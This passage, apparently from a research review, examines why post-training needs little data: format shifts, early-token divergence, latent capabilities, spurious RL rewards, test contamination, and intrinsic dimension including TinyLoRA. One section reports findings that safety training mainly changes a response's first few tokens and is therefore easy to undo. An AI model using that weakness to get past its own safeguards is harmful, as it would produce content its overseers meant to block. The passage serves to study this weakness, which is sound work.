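These results fit poorly with the original hypothesis. The poetry dataset contained only verse, but the model trained on it answered a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose. The mathematics model kept little of its dataset's format, though it often ended unrelated answers with the four hash signs and a number that close each solution in that dataset. Both models switched from continuing a page to answering a question, but mostly answered in a format that their training data did not contain, which the hypothesis does not explain. Not every dataset has this effect, since the model trained on chess games responded to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games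 open in so few ways.

Their last experiment involved no training at all. At each step they multiplied the base model's probability for every token w by a second probability that came from three handwritten rules:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where x is the text so far and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The first rule makes the response more likely to end as it gets longer. The second changes the probabilities of 15 fixed words, making "I" and "We" less likely, for example, because the base model tended to use them to refuse reasonable requests. The third penalises any token that the response already contains. With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons, slightly more than after training on any of the narrow tasks. Dropping any one rule cut the figure to between 10% and 17%.

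None of the rules depends on what the user asked, so the ability to follow the instruction must have come from the base model. That ability probably does not come from instruction data in pretraining, because the training experiments gave similar results on OLMo 7B, whose developers did not deliberately include any such data. However, Hewitt and colleagues tuned the rules by hand, and they describe the outputs as coherent but often not really good answers.

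### Changes near the start of a response

Several groups have measured where in a response the base and post-trained models differ. For a prompt x and a response whose first k − 1 tokens are y_<k, the KL divergence at position k is

D_k = Σ_w π_post(w | x, y_<k) · log( π_post(w | x, y_<k) / π_base(w | x, y_<k) ),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. It is 0 if the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. Lin and colleagues found that it falls over the course of a response. Soon after the fifth token, the post-trained model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and by the end of a response the base model often gave it a probability close to 1.

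Refusals show the same pattern. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured the divergence between safety-trained models and their base versions on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was far higher in the first few tokens than later. Llama 2 7B Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Starting the base models' responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had no safety training, but text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training that changes little beyond the opening leaves the rest of the model's behaviour in place and is easy to undo.

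*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* applies Zhou and colleagues' idea to safety. It treats safety training as teaching the model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and attributes that choice to a small number of neurons. Freezing some of these neurons during later fine-tuning helped the model stay safe while it learned new tasks.

The evidence from preference data is less clear. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut the responses in preference datasets to their opening portion and trained on the shortened versions. DPO on full responses raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 24.9%.

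| Portion of each response kept | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All | 24.9% |
| First 50% | 25.2% |
| First 40% | 24.9% |
| First 33% | 23.5% |
| First 25% | 21.1% |

Reward models also did about as well with the first 40% to 50% of each response as with the whole response. This was true even when people had written the responses, so the effect is not limited to text from language models. Some scores changed a lot even though the overall scores were similar. On one dataset, keeping 40% lowered the reward model's accuracy on chat from 81% to 70% and raised its accuracy on reasoning from 70% to 81%. These results suggest that the second half of a typical response adds little to the comparison between responses. They do not show that the opening words decide it, because 40% of a long response is much more than a few tokens, and the benefit of DPO disappeared with only a quarter of each response.

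Training might change the opening most for at least two reasons. The first is that, as Qi, Panda and colleagues point out, people who write demonstrations do not naturally write a harmful answer that turns into a refusal halfway through, so the model is not trained to change course. The second is mathematical. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) show in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that a change in the model's behaviour after a particular opening counts only in proportion to how often the model writes that opening. If each token has a probability of 90%, a given 50-token opening appears about 0.5% of the time, whereas every response has a first token. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Its main theorem shows that if a base model reliably continues in the direction a long opening has set, supervised fine-tuning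 and DPO mainly change the early tokens.

However, shallow change seems to be a feature of the usual training methods rather than of alignment itself. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses verifiable rewards to train models to reason about safety. On safety prompts, divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response, while on general prompts it stayed very low.

### Style without knowledge

If small datasets mainly teach a style, a weak model trained on a strong model's answers should pick up the strong model's style but not its abilities. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, when they fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of academic knowledge,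 factual questions and coding, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Adding imitation data barely changed the ratings or the benchmark scores, while starting from a larger base model improved both.

Gudibande and colleagues give the example of a question about reinforcement learning algorithms. The imitation model's answer had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong. Raters without expertise or much time can easily miss such errors, so the finding adds to the doubts about LIMA's preference test. But it fits the hypothesis itself rather well, because training on tens of thousands of broad examples changed the model's style and left its knowledge roughly as it was after pretraining.

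Narrow imitation was much more successful. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 examples resembling those in Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, and training on them brought the model's accuracy close to ChatGPT's. It is unclear how much of this gain came from new knowledge, because the benchmark requires an exact match with a reference answer, and learning to give the expected kind of short answer could also raise the score.

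### Training only the output layer

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and a final matrix W turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers froze everything in the base model except this last step, which became

scores = (W + ΔW) h.

Chen and colleagues then trained ΔW to make the base model's probabilities match those of the post-trained model. Since the earlier layers are unchanged, the model processes the text as before and changes only how it chooses the next token. They call whatever ΔW can learn "superficial knowledge".

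The new output layer was enough to stop Llama 2 from giving unsafe or toxic responses in the tests, where the post-trained version gave none either. It was not enough for mathematics or truthfulness.

| Test | Model | Base | New output layer | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | Llama 2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | Llama 2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
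| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The output layer recovered 53% of the gain in mathematics for the smaller model and 62% for the larger one. It also brought the divergence from the post-trained model close to zero for roughly the first ten tokens, but not later. The change from post-training is therefore simplest at the start of responses, where it is also largest.

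One of their examples shows how format and ability overlap. The problem asks for the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model just added the three prices. With the new output layer, it correctly calculated the cost of each item as $204, $160 and $330, but gave the total as $894. The post-trained model got the right answer, $694. The change of style fixed the reasoning about what to multiply, which most people would call a capability, but the total still had one wrong digit. A token-by-token comparison counts that digit as one shifted token, just like "Thank" or "However".

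The percentages do not cleanly separate format from everything else, though. The output layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights and can use any information that is easy to extract from the earlier layers' output. Some of what Chen and colleagues call superficial may therefore be answers that the base model had already computed but did not output.

Other findings also suggest that alignment involves more than format. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) analyses the token patterns of models trained to reason at length, and concludes that their abilities may be less superficial than earlier work on chat models implied. Huang and colleagues found that after other fine-tuning has weakened a model's visible alignment, the model relearns alignment faster than it first learned it. If alignment were only a choice of format, a model that had lost the format should have to relearn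 it from the start.

Format therefore explains why a base model starts to answer questions and sound like an assistant. At least in the models studied, it also explains much of why they refuse requests. It explains only part of the improvement in mathematics, and the rest may reflect a new ability or one that the base model already had but seldom used.

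## Eliciting capabilities the base model already has

A base model can fail at a task it is able to do. It might work through a problem correctly but never state an answer, or it might be capable of two methods and often use the worse one. On the elicitation account, post-training needs little data because it only has to make an existing ability reliable. This account covers more than explanations based on format do, since it can apply to mathematics and code as well as tone. It is also easier to misuse, because after almost any successful training run someone can claim that the base model must already have had the ability.

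### What counts as a latent capability

A latent capability is one that a base model has but does not normally show. Having a capability must mean more than having some chance of producing the right response. The last step of a language model is a softmax, a function that turns the scores for all tokens into probabilities that are never exactly zero, so even a network with random weights could produce any response. If that counted as having a capability, every capability would be latent in every model and the elicitation account could never be wrong.

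Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a stricter test based on a model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can produce in practice given limits on sampling, search and training. Post-training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours already in this set more reliable, and as creation if it adds behaviours to the set. The set depends on the model, the sampling method, how answers are checked and the computing budget, and Li and Liu offer no single way to measure it.

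For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k gives a rough measure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a budget of 1,000 attempts, a model has a 95% chance of at least one success if its chance on each attempt is about 0.3%, but only a 0.1% chance if it is one in a million. A capability can therefore be defined as latent if the base model usually fails on one attempt but succeeds within a budget fixed in advance, and does so more often than guessing would. The comparison with guessing matters because some answers are easy to hit by chance. Answers on AIME, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the right one within 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time.

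Li and Liu distinguish four regimes, according to how hard a behaviour is for the base model to reach:

- **Covered by demonstrations.** The base model already produces the behaviour readily, and the training data contain plenty of it. Answering a question in polite prose is an example, since URIAL's three sample answers were enough to bring it out.
- **In the tail.** The behaviour is rare on any one attempt but turns up under repeated sampling. For example, one base model gives the answer 12.8 to a problem about wind pressure in 6.3% of its attempts, so 50 attempts will include it about 96% of the time.
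- **Behind a barrier.** Success needs a chain of unlikely steps. Suppose that fixing a bug takes ten actions and the model picks the right one 10% of the time. A complete attempt then succeeds once in 10 billion. If a program can check each action separately, the model needs only about 100 tries in all.
- **Unsupported.** The base model has nothing to build on. A 20-digit serial number that a factory assigned after pretraining is an example, because only new information can help.

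Li and Liu define the unsupported regime by a probability of zero. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so the definition makes sense only as a practical limit. Their barrier regime is more useful. A reward for final success barely helps the model fix the ten-step bug, because the model never receives it. A search that preserves partial progress finds the fix, and Li and Liu treat that as creating a capability.

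The name of a training method is not enough to determine whether it elicits behaviours the base model already has or adds new ones. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can add behaviours that the base model almost never produces, while reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty mostly shifts probability among responses that the base model already gives.

### The argument and what would refute it

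The elicitation account explains small datasets with an argument that has three premises:

1. The base model has the capability. This is false if the base model does no better than guessing, within the agreed budget, at a task the trained model can do.
2. Its default behaviour hides the capability. This is false if the base model fails just as often when a prompt gets it to use the right format and its best method.
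3. A small signal identifies the capability. This is false if the examples fit several behaviours and training settles on the wrong one, or if training works equally well without the signal.

If all three hold, a few examples should be enough, because the data only have to elicit a behaviour, not teach it. However, Raghavendra and colleagues found that mathematics scores were still rising after thousands of examples, which suggests that those examples did more than elicit what the model could already do.

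Each of these premises needs its own test, because the success of a small dataset does not establish them. LIMA's results likewise did not establish the superficial alignment hypothesis.

### Training on one mathematics problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied RLVR with a single problem to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model that Alibaba had pretrained heavily on mathematics. Their main example is a problem about the wind pressure on a sail, which requires some algebra and then the cube root of 2,048. The base model usually got the algebra right, and 57.8% of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, although the answer key gives 12.8.

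Training on this problem alone raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on a different single problem raised it to 73.6%, the same score as training on a set of 1,209 problems. The choice of problem mattered little. Of 14 problems that Wang and colleagues tried one at a time, 12 raised the MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points. Of the other two, one had a wrong answer key and still raised the score by 18 points, and one was too hard and still raised it by 9.

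The dataset was tiny, but the training run was large, with the model producing 1,024 responses at every step, or about 1.4 million before it overfitted. By then its reasoning on the sail problem was turning into multilingual gibberish, although its work on the test problems remained readable and accurate. Wang and colleagues also reported results from the checkpoints that did best on the test benchmarks, which somewhat overstates the trained models' performance.

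Even so, most of the mathematics the model used to solve more than 180 additional test problems must have come from pretraining. What the training changed is less clear, because the benchmark's grader checks for an answer inside a LaTeX box, and the base model wrote one in only 60% of its MATH-500 responses. Wang and colleagues therefore ran several controls.

| Treatment of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
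|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Sail problem and a solution in the prompt, no training | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| Training for varied output, no reward | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| Reward for any boxed answer, right or wrong | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Reward for the right answer to the cube root alone | 65.4% | 30.0% |
| Reward for the keyed answer to the sail problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |

Rewarding any boxed answer, correct or not, produced 80% of the gain on MATH-500 and two-thirds of the average gain. The format learned in training included finishing the response as well as boxing the answer. As many as 40% of the base model's responses ended in repetition, which could stop it from reaching an answer. When another language model looked for the correct answer anywhere in the response, it found one in only 35.8% of the base model's responses, compared with 74.6% late in training.

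The prompt result is the best evidence for the second premise because a prompt does not change the model's weights. Training on the sail problem raised the MATH-500 score of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 79.2%, and the prompt achieved most of that gain without any training, raising the score to 75.4%.

The third premise has weaker support. When Wang and colleagues changed the answer key to 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, the smaller model reached only 57.0%. When they changed it to a number the model would never guess, it reached 64.4%. A misleading label does harm, but much of the gain does not depend on a correct one.

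### Rewards without information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on many problems with rewards that were wrong or meaningless. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Response rewarded | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any response, on a coin flip | 21.4 |
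| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

A coin flip carries no information, so the third premise seems to fail. But the same rewards rarely helped Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse, so something in the Qwen models must have determined the direction of the training.

Shao and colleagues found a possible explanation in how Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved problems. In 65% of its responses to MATH-500, it wrote Python code, which it could not run, and predicted the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with any of the weak or spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more. Averaged across the rewards, 58.3% of the accuracy gain came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

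They then tested whether code caused the improvement by making each model begin its response with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. It lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, from 41.6% to 22.2%. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92.2% of its responses but was more accurate without it, and it improved in training mainly by switching to ordinary language. Training therefore moved two closely related Qwen models in opposite directions, each towards the method it was better at. The Llama models never or almost never used code, so they had no good coding habit to amplify.

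Code is only part of the explanation, though. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong answers still improved its MATH-500 score. They suggest that less repetition may also have helped.

Shao and colleagues attribute the ability of random rewards to favour some responses to clipping, a rule that limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards should on average push every response up as much as down, because the training algorithm compares each response with others to the same problem. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token at 1% stops receiving upward pushes once it reaches 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. The model's common habits can therefore gain at the expense of rare ones. In their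 experiments, runs without clipping did not reliably improve, although some did by chance.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. It attributes the gains to the model's strength, since rewards assigned by coin flip reinforce fewer wrong responses when the model is more accurate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

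### Memory or ability?

In July 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that the Qwen models had seen the test problems during training. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

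Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even past their estimate of the base model's ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate all their models, the weak and spurious rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

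The contamination evidence is strong, and it undermines the claim that random rewards brought out *reasoning*, at least on MATH-500. It does not refute elicitation, because a base model can also be able to recall an answer without doing so reliably.

*Mirage or Method?*, a reply from August 2025, argues that the model's existing ability at the task is the important factor, and that spurious rewards can work without contamination on tasks where the model is strong. Spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, Operation and Counterfactual, although it almost never used code. This weakens both the idea that only Qwen models respond to such rewards and the idea that code is always the reason they work.

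*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against a purely contamination-based explanation. It tested a checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B from mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected, task-focused text, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. Coin-flip rewards raised the checkpoint's accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points, and four of eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, however, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

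In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one of 32 runs improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, no run rose above 23%. The training prompts contained no problems, so the model could not have been retrieving their answers. The instruction probably brought out a way of working, and random updates sometimes made it more common.

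They also trained two checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The number of correct responses that happened to be rewarded was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference.

Mao and colleagues prove that their random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. But the highest scores come from picking the best of 32 runs, which requires a test with correct answers. The average scores are much lower and are a better guide to what random rewards can do.

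### Reasoning that supports the answer

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen and Llama models to find out which property of the starting model matters. It trains them under three handicaps: few problems, wrong labels, and rewards based on the model's own output. The table shows the gains from training on eight mathematics problems, measured when the training reward levelled off.

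| Model | Step at which reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on hard science problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

Llama mastered the eight problems fastest, but what it learned transferred least to other problems. Its responses were more varied than Qwen's, so trying too few approaches does not explain the poor transfer. Rahman and colleagues find that the decisive factor is reasoning faithfulness, meaning that the steps in a response logically support its final answer. Llama often reached the right answer through steps that did not justify it. Rewarding such a response reinforces the answer but not a method that would work on other problems.

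One experiment varied the training that Llama 3.2 3B received before reinforcement learning. Some models received supervised fine-tuning on full reasoning for about 43,500 problems, and others on only the final solutions to the same problems. When reinforcement learning used just eight problems, only the models trained on full reasoning improved substantially. They improved most if they had also received continued pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematics before fine-tuning, but this pretraining was not enough without the reasoning examples.

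This experiment shows that earlier training can determine whether eight problems are enough. It is less conclusive about faithfulness, because reasoning examples also change the length and style of a model's responses, and they contained nearly four times as many tokens as the final solutions. A language model also judged which responses were faithful. Still, the result improves the definition of a latent capability. A right answer among many samples is weak evidence of one unless the reasoning behind it is sound, because only sound reasoning gives training something that will generalise.

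Rahman and colleagues also encountered the limit of elicitation. The smaller models solved none of a set of graph puzzles in 16 attempts, so the researchers used only larger models.

### Base models with many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the first premise more directly by comparing models over many attempts. Models trained with RLVR beat their base models on one attempt. But according to Wang and colleagues' summary, the trained models did progressively worse than their base models as the number of attempts (k) increased.

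For example, suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on each attempt. It scores 10% with one attempt (pass@1) and about 99.9% with 64 (pass@64). After training, it always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, so it scores 60% with either one attempt or 64. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve fewer problems than before.

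Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning they studied mostly makes the model better at finding solutions the base model could already sample, as the elicitation account predicts for behaviours the base model rarely produces. Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success at large k, especially when answers are short numbers, so the comparison is most convincing when someone also checks the reasoning.

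The finding applies to particular training runs, not to reinforcement learning in general. On benchmarks where the base model already solves most problems given enough attempts, training can add little at large k. But on Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards took the model past its estimated ceiling.

### Teaching a composition

A clear test of whether training can create a skill needs one that the researchers know the model lacks. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed such a test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that alter a string of letters and gave them meaningless names, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining. They first taught the model what each function did on its own. Then they hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that required applying two functions in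 a row, such as g to a string and then f to the result.

The trained model could then handle longer chains than any in its training, including chains of functions it had not combined before. Neither reinforcement learning on single functions nor supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions to the two-function problems had this effect, so exposure to compositions was not enough by itself. The skill also transferred to a different kind of puzzle, provided the model already had the basic skills for it.

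The model must have solved some two-function problems by chance, since otherwise it would have earned no reward, so a defender of elicitation can fairly say that it could already produce those solutions, though rarely. Success on longer chains is harder to explain this way. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each step of a chain right 30% of the time. It completes a ten-step chain about six times in a million, so 1,000 attempts would give it a 0.6% chance of even one success. If training on short chains raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model has a 35% chance of completing the ten-step chain in a single attempt.

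In this example, training elicits each step but creates the ability to complete the chain, so whether it teaches something new depends on whether the unit of behaviour is the step or the whole chain. Much of the disagreement about whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new may come from researchers choosing different units and different budgets.

### When elicitation explains a result

If the trained model's score is the only evidence for a latent capability, "training elicited the ability" means little more than "training worked". The same is true if the base model's sampling budget is too large, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses that the model produces during training. With a budget as large as the training run, every rewarded response would be within the base model's reach by definition. The run on the sail problem involved over a million responses, far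 more than anyone would normally sample to get an answer.

Elicitation explains the effect of training when measurements of the base model predict that effect. Code reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B meets this standard fairly well. The base model was more accurate when it used code but did not always use it, and a prompt that made it use code raised its score without training. The accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-7B also correctly predicted that using code more often would make that model worse.

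Elicitation explains the part of the gain from the sail problem that a prompt or a reward for boxed answers can reproduce. The remaining seven points or so on MATH-500 could come from more reliable use of reasoning the model already had or from better reasoning, and the controls do not show which. Elicitation would explain Yuan and colleagues' longer chains only if the untrained model could also complete them within a reasonable number of attempts.

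## The low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning

If post-training mostly makes existing abilities reliable, it may not have to change the model very much. Researchers can test this by limiting how many numbers training can adjust, then lowering the limit until performance suffers. The lowest limit at which the model still performs well is the task's intrinsic dimension for that model. Models with hundreds of millions of weights have learned tasks with only a few hundred adjustable numbers, and one experiment used 13.

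### Training along random directions

Let θ₀ be the list of a model's D pretrained weights. Full fine-tuning can change each weight separately. To measure intrinsic dimension, researchers instead write

θ = θ₀ + Pv,

where v is a short vector of d trainable numbers and P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, which stays fixed. Training starts at v = 0, which gives the pretrained model, and adjusts only v. Each number in v moves the whole model along one random direction. With d = 1 the weights can move only along a line, and with d = 2 only across a plane. The researchers repeat the training with different values of d and look for the smallest one that reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning, which they call d₉₀. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the target is 76.5%.

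Chunyuan Li and colleagues devised this method in 2018. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two families of models that learn by filling in hidden words. Storing P in full for RoBERTa-Large with d = 1,000 would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so Aghajanyan and colleagues used a structured random matrix that a computer can apply without storing it. They also trained a separate scale for the change to each layer, and counted those scales as part of d.

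The table shows d₉₀ on two tasks. In MRPC the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in QQP it decides whether two questions do.

| Model | MRPC (about 3,700 examples) | QQP (about 363,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights, yet 207 numbers were enough for MRPC. At four bytes each, they take up 828 bytes.

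The 90% target is lenient because guessing already scores about 50% on a yes-or-no task. If the full score is 85%, the target is 76.5%, which is only about three-quarters of the way from guessing to the full score. But random directions are a crude choice, and Aghajanyan and colleagues expect the true dimension to be much lower than their estimates. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that the measured value depends on the tolerance and the optimiser, so it is not the true dimension. In its experiments on small networks, training a subset of weights chosen using the data often required fewer parameters than training along random directions.

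### What lowers the dimension

Pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning. Aghajanyan and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and estimated d₉₀ every 10,000 steps on six tasks. It fell steadily, although pretraining only taught the model to fill in hidden words and included no training on the six tasks. They could not calculate d₉₀ for some early checkpoints, in some cases because even full fine-tuning did no better than always giving the most common answer. Easier tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, had lower dimensions throughout than a set of logical inference questions known to be hard.

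Larger models also tend to have lower intrinsic dimensions. Aghajanyan and colleagues compared published models from eight families on MRPC and found that d₉₀ fell as the number of weights rose. The trend was visible even though the models also differed in how their developers had trained them, but those differences mean the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The way the examples are written matters too. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, fine-tuned the base model Gemma 3 4B on the same grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, with the solutions written in 14 different styles. For each style, they trained LoRA updates of up to 30 sizes and found the smallest that reached a common level of accuracy on the training problems. The table shows six of the styles and the accuracy a full-sized update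 reached on new problems.

| Style of the training solutions | Parameters needed (millions) | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 | 14.9% |
| Very short, mostly equations | 533 | 44.6% |
| One or two sentences | 3.9 | 59.0% |
| One or two sentences plus eight irrelevant steps | 1,969 | 23.0% |
| Unrestricted reasoning from a larger Gemma model | 2.1 | 67.5% |
| A program that a computer then runs | 1.5 | 62.8% |

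(The largest figure exceeds the size of the model because a full-rank LoRA update has two matrices for every original one.)

The model needed about 3,500 times as many parameters when trained on answers alone as when trained on programs. It probably had to memorise many of the answers, since it had no steps to learn from. Across the 14 styles, lower intrinsic dimension went with higher accuracy on new problems (rank correlation 0.93). Intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the model, the task and the text that presents the task. Prasad and colleagues measured it with LoRA and a shared threshold, so their estimates of millions of parameters are not comparable with the hundreds reported by Aghajanyan and colleagues.

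### TinyLoRA

LoRA became a standard way of making small updates, but even its smallest setting trains about three million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that updates this small match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, perhaps because rewards carry so little information. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues asked how much smaller the update could get.

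They started from an earlier method called LoRA-XS. A mathematical technique called singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix W into directions, ranked by how strongly W acts along each of them. LoRA-XS keeps the top r directions in three fixed matrices, U, S and V, and trains only a small r-by-r matrix R that recombines them:

W′ = W + U S R Vᵀ.

With r = 1, this requires one number for each weight matrix, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 560 such matrices. TinyLoRA goes further by making R a weighted sum of fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u:

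W′ = W + U S (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ.

Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and different weight matrices can share them. If every matrix uses the same v, the whole update consists of u numbers, and u can be as low as 1.

In the best-known experiment, Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR on GSM8K. At 16 bits each, these parameters take up 26 bytes. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. In a second experiment, they trained the same model on harder competition problems. Its GSM8K accuracy before training was 88.2%, a figure taken from earlier work, and training 13 parameters raised it to 91.8%, a gain of only 3.6 points.

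*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 90.9% for the untrained model. The two baselines describe the same weights, so the 12-point difference between them must come from the prompt, the grading or other test settings. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore be adaptation to one test format.

The harder benchmarks leave more room for improvement. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on the competition problems, with the number of trained parameters in brackets.

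| Model | Untrained | Smallest update | About 200 | About 400–500 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 37.1% (16) | 45.0% (252) | 46.1% (504) | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 50.1% (13) | 53.2% (196) | 54.4% (392) | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | – | 43.7% (196) | 52.8% (392) | 59.5% |

Training 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87% of it. But the developers had already post-trained this model, so most of the change from a base model to an assistant came before the experiment. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, training 196 parameters produced only 29% of the full gain. Kulkarni and colleagues' results for the general-purpose base model Qwen2.5-7B fall in between. Training 256 parameters raised its MATH-500 score by 16.9 points, compared with 28.5 for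 a LoRA update of 81 million parameters.

Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, larger models needed to update fewer parameters, both in absolute number and as a share of the model, to reach 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning. This agrees with Aghajanyan and colleagues' finding on much older models. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful of parameters for many tasks, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. The trend also does not carry over between families, since Llama models generally needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models. They suspect that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

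Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to a robot-control model, training between a handful and a few hundred parameters to change how high the robot carries an object.

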